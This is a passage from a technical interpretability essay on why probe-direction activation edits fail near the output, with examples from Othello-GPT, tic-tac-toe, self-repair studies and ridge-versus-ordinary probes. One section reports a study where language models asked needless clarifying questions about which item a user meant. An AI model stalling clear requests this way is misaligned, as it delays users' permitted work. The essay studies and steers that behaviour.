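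Patching whole vectors shows only the depth at which an effect appears or disappears. In the tic-tac-toe model, the relevant information reaches the answer position somewhere between layers 21 and 25. This doesn't show whether the model still uses any particular feature of the board, because the patch also transfers any computation already done towards choosing the move.

One control suggests that the model hasn't quite finished this work by layer 25. When Nagar and Tan patched in the vector from an unrelated board, the model chose that board's move in only 12 of 100 cases, according to their appendix. If the vector held a finished answer, that answer should transfer from any board. The last three blocks may therefore still compare the move with the rest of the prompt, perhaps because the unrelated board's best move is often illegal on the board described there.

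### Editing a decision and editing a belief

The Othello edits belong in the last row of the table, as does an experiment by Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026). They gave language models a short request, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items. The model had to act on one item or ask a question. Many models asked which item the user meant even when only one fitted the request. The study covers the five model families, out of thirteen, that made this mistake but also sometimes acted correctly.

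Zavattari and colleagues fitted a probe at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would ask or act. With d as the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they edited a single layer so that the activation had a chosen value τ along d:

z′ = z + (τ − z·d)d.

The milder edit sets τ to the average value in cases where the model acts. The stronger edit sets τ beyond that average by the full distance between the two groups. The table gives the share of unnecessary questions that each edit turned into actions, with layers numbered as in the paper.

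| Model | Layers | Edited layer | Milder edit | Stronger edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 28 | 20% | 97% |
| gemma-2-2b | 26 | 21 | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 21 | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 40 | 22 | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 22 | 75% | 100% |

The effect begins abruptly. In the Qwen model, the stronger edit had no effect at layers 12 and 20, but worked in 23 per cent of cases at layer 24 and 97 per cent at layer 28, the last layer tested. In three other model families, the effect stayed roughly level after it began. In Phi-4, for example, the edit worked every time from layer 22 to layer 34. Random directions almost never changed the decision, but the researchers tested them only with the milder edit, which moves the activations very little along a random direction.

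This level profile differs from the one in Othello-GPT, probably because the edited direction represents the decision itself. The reply has to start with one of two words, so the edit can act directly through the unembedding, much like steering the taxi model's direction of travel in the previous section.

A better comparison with the Othello board is the model's belief about whether the request is ambiguous. Zavattari and colleagues could also read this belief from the activations. In four of the five families, it was mostly correct even when the model asked an unnecessary question. They edited the belief in two of these families, Qwen and gemma. Making the request seem clearer removed at most 1 of 74 questions in one family and none of 76 in the other. Making it seem ambiguous produced a question in none of 13 cases in one family and 1 of 12 in the other. These samples are too small to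 rule out a moderate effect.

This experiment includes a control that the late Othello edits lack, since changing the decision direction at the same token does work. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had recorded the size of each edit. They conclude that the model represents the request as clear but doesn't use this information to determine whether to ask. The model may also use the information at earlier tokens, which the edit leaves unchanged. Either way, the result differs from late inertness, where a feature affects the prediction in earlier layers but not in later ones.

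Nagar and Tan report a similar failure with whose turn it is in tic-tac-toe. A probe in the middle layers decodes the turn perfectly, but adding the difference-in-means direction for the turn never made the model output a move for the other player, at any of the six layers tested. Random directions of the same size did disrupt the output when the edits were very large, so edits of that size were strong enough to have an effect. But the turn can also be computed from the prompt, so the model may have another way to get it.

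### Can a small direction have a large effect?

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* finds that the size of a signal is a poor guide to its importance. The researchers computed the difference between the average text and image representations in models trained on both. They then removed this direction while the models solved text-only problems.

In Chameleon-7B, removing this direction at a single early layer, L5, lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on a logic task by 5.6 points. Yet the direction accounts for only 0.14 per cent of the activation's squared length at that layer, once the average activation is subtracted. A method that looks for the largest patterns in the activations could easily miss it. A probe along the direction is still most accurate at the layer where removing it does the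 most damage, so its small share of the activation doesn't make it a poor decoder.

BAGEL, discussed in the first section, has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. In the understanding pathway, the probe is 73 per cent accurate, but the direction it finds does not steer the model. Removing the corresponding direction for the generation pathway, however, harms spatial tasks more than logic tasks.

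The best layers for these edits also vary widely. They are early in Chameleon-7B and most of the Qwen3-VL models, but late in BAGEL (L21 to L27) and Liquid (L27). The paper links this variation to how each architecture brings in visual information. In Liquid, the best layer is so close to the output that the edit may act mostly through the unembedding.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) provides broader evidence that late layers are good places to influence the output. The study examined 100 sparse-autoencoder features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the network tended to respond to particular input tokens, while those in the last third tended to promote particular output tokens when amplified. Features in between scored low on both measures.

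The middle features may still be important. Arad and colleagues measure a feature's effect on the output by checking whether amplifying it promotes the tokens that the logit lens associates with it. A feature that represents who owns an Othello square would score poorly on this test, because the moves that become legal because of that square depend on the rest of the board.

### What carries over from synthetic tasks?

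As in models trained on synthetic tasks, probes can read some features in pretrained language models even though editing along the same directions doesn't change the output. Editing too early is also a problem in pretrained models, because the relevant information hasn't yet reached the edited position. The exact layers differ, and even the change at half depth may depend on the training data.

Csordás and colleagues found that pretrained models don't use more layers for harder problems or for later steps in a calculation. But transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps. Those trained to predict only the answer used more layers for it than those trained to predict the question too. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on similar arithmetic made little difference in most examples. This comparison relies on inspecting a few examples by eye, but it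 suggests that findings from a small model trained on one task may not apply to a model trained on general text.

Edits are also harder to check in ordinary text, where no rules determine what the new prediction should be. If an edit fails, the researchers may have chosen the wrong labels, as happened with black and white discs in Othello-GPT. Some facts have known values, such as the birth years that researchers have probed for in Llama-2-7B, but these values do not change as the model reads.

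The tic-tac-toe and agent experiments avoid part of this problem because they test pretrained models on tasks with known rules. But their prompts describe the whole board or list all the items, so the model can look the information up again instead of keeping track of it. A closer test would be to give a pretrained model only a list of moves, then edit its representation of the board one layer at a time.

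## Does a failed edit near the output show that the feature is no longer used?

An edit can affect the prediction only through the computation after it, and little computation is left near the output. So a late edit may fail because the model no longer uses the feature, or because the remaining computation cannot turn the edited feature into a different prediction.

Suppose that an experimenter adds αv to the residual stream at layer n, and let Δₖ be the resulting change in what each later block k adds. The logits then change by roughly

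U(αv + Δₙ₊₁ + … + Δ_N).

Each step towards the output removes one Δ. After layer N none are left, and the change is just αUv.

### What the unembedding can see

Othello-GPT's residual stream has 512 dimensions, and its unembedding U turns them into 60 logits. A linear map from 512 numbers to 60 must ignore at least 452 dimensions. An edit that lies entirely within those dimensions leaves every logit unchanged, however large it is. (The models that Chawla and colleagues trained have 66 tokens, so the figure for them is 446.)

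This count shows that a late edit can be invisible, but it doesn't show that any particular edit is. On average, a random direction has about 12 per cent of its squared length within the 60 visible dimensions, enough for a large edit to have some effect. But U can't respond separately to every change on the board, because there are only 60 logits and it takes 124 numbers to describe who owns each of the 64 squares and whether each of the 60 playable ones is empty. At least 64 independent combinations of changes to those numbers therefore can't affect the output directly.

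The final layer normalisation complicates this slightly. It divides the stream by a scale S, which grows with the length of the vector, so even an edit that U ignores can change the logits by changing S. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the size of this effect for the case where they replace the output of an attention head. For an added vector, their formula becomes

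change in logits = (S/S′ − 1) × logits + αUv/S′,

where S′ is the scale after the edit and U now includes the learned weights of the normalisation. (The formula leaves out a constant offset.) If U ignores v, the second term is zero and the first multiplies all the logits by the same factor. An edit that raises S by 10 per cent shrinks every logit by 9 per cent, which makes the model less confident but doesn't change which moves it ranks highest. Nor does it affect the cosine similarity that Hazineh and colleagues used, because cosine similarity ignores length.

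### Why the unembedding can't work out the legal moves

Even if the edited direction affects U's output, U can't use it to compute which Othello moves are legal. A move is legal only if several squares have the right contents together, and U is a linear map, so it only adds up the contributions of separate squares.

C3 has two squares to its left (B3 and A3) and two above it (C2 and C1). If discs fill all four squares and no other line through C3 allows a capture, a move on C3 is legal when B3 is the opponent's and A3 is the player's own, or when C2 is the opponent's and C1 is the player's own.

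| B3 | A3 | C2 | C1 | Is C3 legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theirs | Mine | Mine | Theirs | Yes |
| Mine | Theirs | Theirs | Mine | Yes |
| Theirs | Theirs | Theirs | Theirs | No |
| Mine | Mine | Mine | Mine | No |

Each square is "mine" on one of the two legal boards and "theirs" on the other, and the same is true of the two illegal boards. Any weighted sum of these features therefore gives the two pairs the same total score, so it can't put both legal boards above a cut-off and both illegal boards below it. A weighted sum could still handle either line alone.

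Unlike U, a block has a non-linear MLP, so it can compute whether C3 is legal. Once the blocks have added the result to the stream, U only has to read it. Changing the owner of A3 after that doesn't change the stored result.

Emptiness is an exception because a move on an occupied square is never legal, so U could lower that move's score directly, without information about any other square. Hazineh and colleagues' comparison always fills one square and empties another, so an edit at layer 8 could have had part of the right effect. The logits barely changed, which suggests that U makes little use of emptiness in the form their probe reads.

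### A worked example

An invented network with six blocks shows how these facts produce the familiar pattern. Let e, y and m be 1 if a square is empty, the next square is the opponent's and the one after that is the player's own. Otherwise they are 0. A fourth number, g, stands for the move on the empty square and starts at 0. The stream stores each number along its own direction, and the unembedding reads only g:

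logit = 10g.

The first example is a single block that adds ReLU(e + y + m − 2) to g. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the block adds 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With e = y = m = 1, the logit is 10. Setting m to 0 before the block gives ReLU(0) = 0, so the logit falls to 0, but setting m to 0 after the block leaves g at 1 and the logit at 10. A probe decodes m perfectly in both places, because the block doesn't change it.

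The same work can be spread over six blocks. Block 1 writes e, y and m. Blocks 2 and 3 compare m with the list of moves, and each corrects half of any error. Blocks 4 and 5 each add ½ReLU(e + y + m − 2) to g. Block 6 does something unrelated. The table shows the effect of setting m to 0 after each block in turn.

| Edited layer | m as block 4 reads it | m as block 5 reads it | Logit | Fall in logit |
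|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The effect of editing m peaks in the middle layers and disappears in the last two, even though m can be decoded perfectly at every layer. Early edits have little effect because blocks 2 and 3 partly restore m. The effect declines after layer 3 because fewer blocks are left to read m.

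The last two zeros have different causes. After layer 5, block 6 could still read m and change the answer, so the failed edit shows that block 6 doesn't read m. After layer 6, no block remains to read m, so the edit would fail however the blocks use it. If block 6 also read m, and blocks 4, 5 and 6 each supplied a third of g, the fall would be 3.3 after layer 5 but still 0 after layer 6.

### What the one-layer model shows

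This argument undermines the conclusion of Hazineh and colleagues that their one-layer model doesn't use its board. Layer 1 is also that model's last layer, so the edit should fail there even if the block relied heavily on the board.

This depends on exactly where Chiu and colleagues made the edit, because if they edited the block's input, the whole block would still process the edited vector. They describe replacing the last activation vector in the chosen layer, and note that the probe "can only be applied to the last layer" of the one-layer model. The probe accuracies also suggest that "layer 1" means the output of the first block. Before that block, the vector at the last position contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence, and Garg's baselines show that even the last few moves are not enough to match the probe's accuracy.

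A probe placed after the only block may also decode board information that the block could not have used. Attention runs first and gathers information from earlier moves. The MLP can use what attention has gathered about the board, but not the output it then adds itself. The probe reads both together, so the board it decodes may combine information that helped determine the moves with information added too late to be used.

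A fairer test would edit the residual stream between attention and the MLP, where a non-linear step still follows. In the eight-layer model, a probe at that point in block 1 can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones almost perfectly, so there would at least be something to edit. If editing the board representation there still had no effect on the moves, while another edit of similar size did, that would support the claim that the one-layer model doesn't use a board representation. Its high rate of legal moves doesn't show this, because either a rough board representation or simple cues could produce that rate.

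The edit at layer 4 of the four-layer model fails for the same reason, since no block follows that layer. Only the failure at layer 3 of that model needs a different explanation.

### Can later layers hide an edit?

Remaining computation can also work against an edit, because it gives later components the chance to compensate through self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied this in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts and measured how the logit of the model's original answer changed.

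"The Hydra Effect" compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much removing the layer's output changes the answer's logit when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is how much the logit changes when later components can respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller, even though removing a layer's output should also harm later layers that depend on it. Often a later attention layer increased its contribution to the answer, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported that answer was missing. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

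McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small equation,

y = x + f(x, u),

where x normally equals the input u. Let f be 0 when x = u and u otherwise. If an experimenter sets x to 0, then f supplies the missing u, and y doesn't change. The experiment suggests that x is unimportant, although x normally produces the whole answer.

Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads in several families of language model, on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as

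change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

For example, if a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair on average, but the amount varied between tokens, from close to zero to more than the contribution lost by removing the head.

These experiments remove a component's output, whereas the Othello experiments change a feature that many components may have written. McGrath and colleagues list whether features also undergo self-repair as an open question. Nanda and colleagues suggest self-repair as one reason they had to edit several layers of Othello-GPT, and a block that flips an edited disc back to its original colour does something similar. However, restoring the board from earlier moves is different from leaving the board edited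 and compensating in the move scores, and the worked example includes only restoration.

### Why self-repair should matter least near the output

Self-repair requires components after the edit. An edit at layer 1 of Othello-GPT leaves seven blocks that could compensate, an edit at layer 7 leaves one, and an edit at layer 8 leaves none. Self-repair should therefore weaken early edits more than late ones, but the puzzling failures are in the last two layers. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, removing an early attention layer had a large total effect and almost no direct effect. Removing one of the very last layers had only a direct effect.

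Normalisation can still compensate for an edit after the last block. Rushing and Nanda tested this in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Attention and the MLP within each of its blocks both read the block's input, so only normalisation can compensate for a change to a head in the last block. They replaced one such head's output with its output on unrelated text, and looked at the 2 per cent of tokens where the head had the most direct effect. For 91 per cent of those tokens the scale S fell, which amplified everything else in the stream and restored part of the lost logit. Across many layers and models, normalisation made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on such tokens, though they caution that this figure is only a rough indication. In Othello-GPT, normalisation can shrink or amplify the effect of an edit at layer 8, but it can't turn the right set of moves back into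 the wrong one.

Repair also doesn't decline steadily with depth. McGrath and colleagues found that changes in later components followed the removed layer's direct effect most closely when they removed layer 23 of 32. A single MLP can also do a lot of repair. Rushing and Nanda removed a head in the second-to-last block of Llama-7B and found that one neuron in the final MLP often made up for a tenth of the head's direct effect.

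Block 8 of Othello-GPT might therefore cancel part of the effect of an edit at layer 7. But for self-repair to leave almost no effect, one part of the block would have to adjust the move predictions to match the changed board while another part cancelled almost all of that adjustment. In the factual prompts, repair was incomplete on average at every layer past 13. So self-repair could weaken a late edit, but it is unlikely to explain one that has almost no effect.

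### Which late failures are informative?

The table groups the failed late edits from the Othello and object-counting experiments by what could still respond to them. "Expected" means the edit should fail to produce the right new prediction even if the model relied on the feature earlier.

| Model and feature | Edited layer | What could still respond | What the failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, 1 layer: board | 1 | Normalisation and unembedding | Expected |
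| Othello, 4 layers: board | 3 | Block 4 | Evidence about block 4 |
| Othello, 4 layers: board | 4 | Normalisation and unembedding | Expected |
| Othello, 8 layers: board | 7 | Block 8 | Evidence about block 8 |
| Othello, 8 layers: board | 8 | Normalisation and unembedding | Expected |
| Othello and NoMidFlip: which game | 6 and 7 | Blocks 7 and 8, then block 8 alone | Evidence about those blocks |
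| Othello and NoMidFlip: which game | 8 | Normalisation and unembedding | Expected |
| Counting: object patches | 10 and 11 of 12 | Blocks 11 and 12, then block 12 alone | Evidence about those blocks |
| Counting: object patches | 12 | Nothing | Guaranteed |

Only the edit in the last row is guaranteed to have no effect, because the counting model takes its answer from a different token. In the other final layers, an edit could still change the logits. Editing the Othello board at layer 8 barely changed them because the unembedding depends little on the edited directions.

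In the original experiment, only one of the failures in the "last two layers" is informative, the one at layer 7, because block 8 could still have used the edited board. A last block may do more than pass on a finished answer, since the final MLP of the Sudoku model still helps to choose the cell. The failure at layer 7 is therefore evidence that block 8 makes little use of the board, at least along the directions that Hazineh and colleagues edited.

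The strength of this evidence depends on how small an effect the experiment could have detected. If blocks 2 to 8 all read the board and contributed equally to the moves, an edit at layer 7 would have a seventh of the full effect. If the full effect lowered a move's logit from 10 to 0, this edit would lower it only to about 8.6. The move might well stay among the model's top choices, in which case a count of illegal moves would show no change, though cosine similarity might show a small one. Without figures for the late edits, we can't rule out that block 8 reads the board and contributes modestly.

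Averages can also hide a component that matters only in certain positions. In their model of standard Othello and NoMidFlip, Chawla and colleagues identified three components that determine which game's rules apply when a sequence is legal in both: the MLP in block 4, one attention head in block 5 and the MLP in block 5. Disabling them reduced the total probability of legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability of moves that are legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A late block could similarly use the board to settle a few difficult moves. A test that averages over all moves would barely detect this, and one limited to moves whose legality depends on the edited disc would be more likely to.

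### Finding the blocks that read a feature

A single-layer edit changes the input to every later block. Path patching instead changes the input to one component without changing the inputs to the others. Rushing and Nanda, who credit the method to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, recommend it as one way to limit the side effects of ablations.

To find out whether block k reads the board, an experimenter would first run the model normally and save what each block receives and adds. The next step is to run block k again with an edited input and see how its output changes:

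Δₖ = Fₖ(zₖ₋₁ + αv) − Fₖ(zₖ₋₁).

Here Fₖ is everything the block adds to the stream. All the other blocks keep their saved outputs. Finally, the experimenter adds only Δₖ to the final vector and applies the unembedding. The edit αv itself never reaches the output, so any change in the logits must come from block k's response to the edited board. Repeating this for each block shows which blocks read the board and how much each contributes to the moves.

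In the worked example, feeding m = 0 to block 4 alone lowers the logit by 5, and so does feeding it to block 5 alone. Feeding it to block 6 alone doesn't change the logit. These results show directly which blocks read m, whereas an edit at layer 1 shows only their combined effect after blocks 2 and 3 have partly restored m.

Path patching adds little to single-layer edits for the last block, because the difference between the effects of the same edit at layers 7 and 8 is already roughly UΔ₈, the contribution of block 8. Hazineh and colleagues found little change at either layer, so this contribution is probably small, although they fitted a separate probe at each layer, so the two edits were not the same. Path patching would add more for blocks 5, 6 and 7, because a single-layer edit combines each block's contribution with those of later blocks.

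For Othello, the experimenter could use the edit to flip one disc, then check whether Δₖ raises the scores of moves that the flip makes legal and lowers the scores of moves that it makes illegal. To count as evidence that block k doesn't use the feature, a failed test would still need a control edit that works and an edit direction that block k reads.

Adding Δ₅ straight to the final vector also misses indirect effects, such as when block 5 uses the board to compute something that block 7 then turns into moves. The experimenter can let the later blocks respond to Δ₅ while still hiding αv from them, but they can then compensate for the change. A block that would read the board only if an earlier block had failed to do so shows no effect in either version.

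## Could the probe point in a direction that the model does not read?

Even if block 8 of Othello-GPT still uses the board, an edit at layer 7 will fail unless it changes the residual stream in a direction that block 8 reads. Hazineh and colleagues took their directions from linear probes fitted to recover the board, regardless of how the model uses it. Their edit may therefore have failed because block 8 does not read the probe's direction.

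The probe may have found a direction that predicts the board well but that no later block reads. Alternatively, the late layers may have re-encoded the board along new directions, suited to the last block and the unembedding, while the old directions remain where a probe can still find them. Fitting the probe differently should make the edit work in the first case, but in the second an experimenter has to find the new directions.

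### Why reading and steering need different directions

A probe's weights have to pick up the feature and also cancel whatever else varies in the same activations. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate this with two sensors that record brain activity. One records a signal s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance:

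x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers s exactly, so the best weights for reading s are (1, −1). But when s changes, only x₁ changes, so the data moves in the direction (1, 0).

Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ are two dimensions of a residual stream, and that an experimenter adds α(1, −1) to raise s. This is equivalent to raising the signal by 2α and lowering the disturbance by α, so the edit also changes something else that the model may use. If a later component has weights r, an edit αv changes what it reads by α(r·v), which can be close to zero even if the probe's reading changes a lot.

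In another of their examples, two classes have different averages on the first channel and the same average on the second. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the best classifier uses the second channel to cancel noise in the first. It gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, although the second channel alone carries no information about the class. Cancelling the noise raises the correlation with the correct label from 0.83 to 0.92.

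To find the direction in which a feature moves the data, Haufe and colleagues multiply the probe's weights w by the covariance matrix of the data, Σ:

a ∝ Σw.

For a least-squares probe, a is proportional to the covariance between each activation and the feature. If the feature is either present or absent, a has the same direction as the difference in means. This may partly explain why difference-in-means edits moved the taxi in 93 per cent of scenes in TaxiGPT, while probe edits did so in at most 59 per cent. However, a only shows where the activations vary with the feature, and later blocks may not read it there. The theory comes from recordings of brain activity, where nobody can edit the signal and observe the result.

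### How a probe comes to depend on quiet directions

A probe can also put most of its weight on directions in which the activations barely vary. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows how this happens in ordinary least squares, and how ridge regression, which penalises large weights, counteracts it. The paper describes the activations by their principal components, which are directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the data, so each direction's weight has its own equation.

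Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along one such direction and fⱼ the value of the feature, both measured from their averages over n examples. The fit chooses the weight w that minimises

Σⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σⱼzⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ) + λw = 0, so

w = Σⱼzⱼfⱼ / (Σⱼzⱼ² + λ) = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

Ordinary least squares has λ = 0, so a tiny covariance produces a large weight if the variance is even smaller. A direction unrelated to the feature still has some covariance with it by chance, typically of size σ_vσ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the feature. Dividing by the variance σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v shrinks. With λ above zero, the weight shrinks towards zero instead.

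The invented numbers below show the effect for a feature with a variance of 1.

| | Loud direction | Quiet direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the feature | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Weight when λ = 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Weight when λ/n = 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.099 |

On its own, the loud direction accounts for 25 per cent of the feature's variance and the quiet one for 1 per cent. Yet the unpenalised probe (λ = 0) gives the quiet direction 20 times as much weight. The smallest edit that raises this probe's reading by 1 moves the activation by 0.005 in the loud direction. The corresponding edit for the ridge probe moves it by 1.94, nearly 400 times as far. If a later block reads only the loud direction, only the ridge edit will affect it much, even though each edit raises its own probe's reading by 1.

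As λ becomes very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances. The probe then points in the direction a, which Haufe and colleagues recommend for finding where a signal lies.

### Comparing probes with directions found by editing

Emneby and colleagues compared ordinary and ridge probes with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts from a random direction, swaps the component along it between pairs of inputs, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the swap changes the output as it should. How well the direction reads the feature plays no part in the search. For the ridge probes, the researchers tried about a dozen values of λ and kept the one whose edits worked best.

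The researchers first tested a four-layer transformer trained on a hidden Markov process, which moves between three hidden states and emits one of three tokens at each step. To predict the next token, a model needs the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. They fitted their probes after the final normalisation, just before the unembedding, on every possible sequence of up to eight tokens. They then edited the belief state and compared the model's prediction with the one the new belief implies.

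They also tested Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts on the birth years of people born between 1900 and 1999. At layer 8, they swapped the component along one direction between two people and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the other person's. Both errors in the table are mean squared errors.

| Model | Direction | Reading error | Error after the edit | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
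|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov | Ordinary probe | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.214 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 89.8° |
| Hidden Markov | Ridge probe | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.002 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Hidden Markov | DAS | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.002 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both models, the ordinary probe reads the feature best and steers worst. In Llama, its edit is no better than doing nothing, which also gives an error of 13.7. (The belief state needs a plane rather than a single direction, so the angle for the hidden Markov model is the larger of the two angles between planes.)

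Testing the probe on new data doesn't reliably reveal the problem. On held-out birth years, the ordinary probe's reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's stayed at about 0.28. But on held-out sequences from the hidden Markov process, the ordinary probe still read the belief state about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe.

In the hidden Markov model, a single direction held 91.5 per cent of the ordinary probe's squared weight, although that direction's variance was only about 10⁻¹⁸. This may be an artefact of measuring after normalisation, which subtracts the average across dimensions and so leaves one direction constant apart from rounding errors. Removing that direction would probably not fix the probe, because DAS still found no direction that affected the output when the researchers restricted it to the seven directions with the most weight.

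The Llama comparison has a different weakness. Swapping a component moves the activation only as far as two inputs naturally differ, and the variances in the table imply that the swaps were typically about 13 times smaller along the ordinary probe's direction than along the ridge probe's. The result shows that natural variation along the ordinary probe's direction hardly matters, but a larger change might still have an effect. Even DAS worked only partially, reducing the typical error from 3.7 decades to 2.5, and the researchers measured this on the same data they used for the search.

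Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) report a similar failure in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained two-block transformers on artificial languages and used sparse autoencoders to look for features after the first block, where the second block could still use them. In a language of arithmetic expressions, one feature was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression. Fixing it at zero, or at plus or minus its largest value, did not change how many expressions the model then wrote. When they trained the autoencoders to favour features that affect the output, they often found such features. A readable feature with no effect is therefore poor evidence that the layer has no features of that kind that the model uses.

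### Why a late edit is easier for a belief state than for a board

The hidden Markov experiment is a clear example of a late edit that fails because of its direction. But a working direction was bound to exist there, because the probability of each next token is a weighted sum of the beliefs:

P(next token) = Σᵢ bᵢ P(next token | state i),

where bᵢ is the probability of hidden state i. Three probabilities that add up to one have two degrees of freedom, and so do the beliefs. Each belief state also gives a different prediction. An edit just before the unembedding can thus produce the right prediction for any belief, provided that it moves the activation within the plane that the unembedding reads. Information in the other 62 of the 64 dimensions can help a probe, but it can't affect the probabilities.

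This may also explain why the ordinary probe recovers the beliefs more accurately than DAS. The unembedding produces logits, which are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, so the beliefs lie along curves in that plane. A linear fit within the plane is therefore slightly off, and an ordinary probe can correct it with information from the invisible dimensions.

After layer 8, there is no direction for the Othello board that the model could use to find the legal moves, because no weighted sum of the board's squares gives them. After layer 7, block 8 could still combine a square with its neighbours, so a better direction might succeed where the probe's direction failed.

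### Has the model re-encoded the board?

A probe fitted at layer 6 of Othello-GPT is clearly less accurate at layers 7 and 8, while probes fitted at those layers remain accurate. Either re-encoding or a change in the surrounding activity could cause this. In the two-sensor example, suppose the disturbance disappears from the first sensor, so x₁ = s and x₂ = d. The best weights change from (1, −1) to (1, 0), and the old probe now outputs s − d, even though the signal still moves the data in the same direction. A better test of re-encoding would compare the difference-in-means directions across layers instead of the probes.

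Re-encoding could also mean that the late layers have turned the board into something else, such as scores for moves. In that case, an edit to the board will fail because the model has already used the board, which is the original explanation. Re-encoding is a separate explanation only if block 8 still uses information about who owns a square and reads it along a new direction.

That direction may also depend on the rest of the board, as the direction for a Markov chain depended on the current token in the last layers of Yan and colleagues' model. If so, a single average direction for each square could fail at layer 7 even though directions specific to each board state would work.

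### Does the objection apply to the original edit?

Chiu and colleagues search for a vector z′ from which the probe decodes the desired board, and many vectors meet this condition. The probe's probabilities constrain the search even less than its 192 outputs do. As Lee and colleagues point out, adding the same vector to all three of a square's probe directions leaves that square's probabilities unchanged, so at most 128 dimensions affect the probe's probabilities.

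If gradient descent starts from the original vector z, it changes z only along the probe's own directions. With a squared-error loss, the search leads to

z′ = z + W⁺(s′ − Wz),

where s′ is the desired output and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. This is the smallest change that gives the desired reading. Haufe and colleagues note that the pseudoinverse generally differs from the directions in which features move the data.

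The later paper instead mentions an inverse map from boards to activations, which could mean two different things.

| Procedure | What the edit changes | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Search from the original vector | Only the probe's reading directions | Yes |
| Learn a map that undoes W, using only the probe | The board reading, plus arbitrary changes elsewhere | Yes |
| Learn to predict real activations from boards | The whole vector, which becomes typical of the new board | Much less, but the edit erases other information |

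The last procedure regresses activations on board states, which is a way to calculate the directions that Haufe and colleagues recommend. Neither write-up states where the search starts or which loss it minimises, so a reader would have to check the team's released code to find out which procedure they used. The logits are stable after edits at layer 8, which suggests that the search starts from the original vector, so the objection probably applies.

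It is harder to tell how much quiet directions harm the Othello probes. The training set has more than 59 million positions, so chance covariances are tiny. But a real covariance in a quiet direction has the same effect as a chance one, which is why the ordinary probe failed on the hidden Markov data even though those data were exhaustive. Also, the theory covers regression, whereas the Othello probes are classifiers.

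The training method may have helped. Chiu and colleagues trained their probes with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. For a least-squares probe that starts at zero, t steps of plain gradient descent with step size η give the weight

w = (covariance / variance) × (1 − (1 − η × variance)ᵗ).

When the variance is very small, this is approximately ηt × covariance, so stopping after a limited number of steps suppresses low-variance directions much as a ridge penalty does. Adam changes the step sizes, so the formula only roughly describes these probes.

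The edits in the middle layers are evidence against a general fault in the probes, because the same fitting method produced directions that worked at layer 6. Lee and colleagues also got close to zero errors when they added probe directions at every layer, and when they used a pseudoinverse to edit through a more structured probe. These results don't isolate layer 7, but they show that probe directions in Othello-GPT are often good for steering. A direction that the model does not read can explain the late failure only if the probes get worse at steering between layers 6 and 7. This could happen because the residual stream contains more information about legal moves by layer 7. A legal move on C3 gives clues about the squares around it, so a late probe could read part of the board from the model's answer.

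### When a search succeeds for the wrong reason

Searching for a direction that works creates the opposite risk. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that swapping the component along a direction can change the output as expected even if the model does not normally use that direction. It takes two perpendicular directions of length 1. The disconnected direction, v_c, varies with the feature but can't affect the output. The dormant direction, v_d, can affect the output but doesn't vary with the feature. A search may combine them:

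v = (v_c + v_d)/√2.

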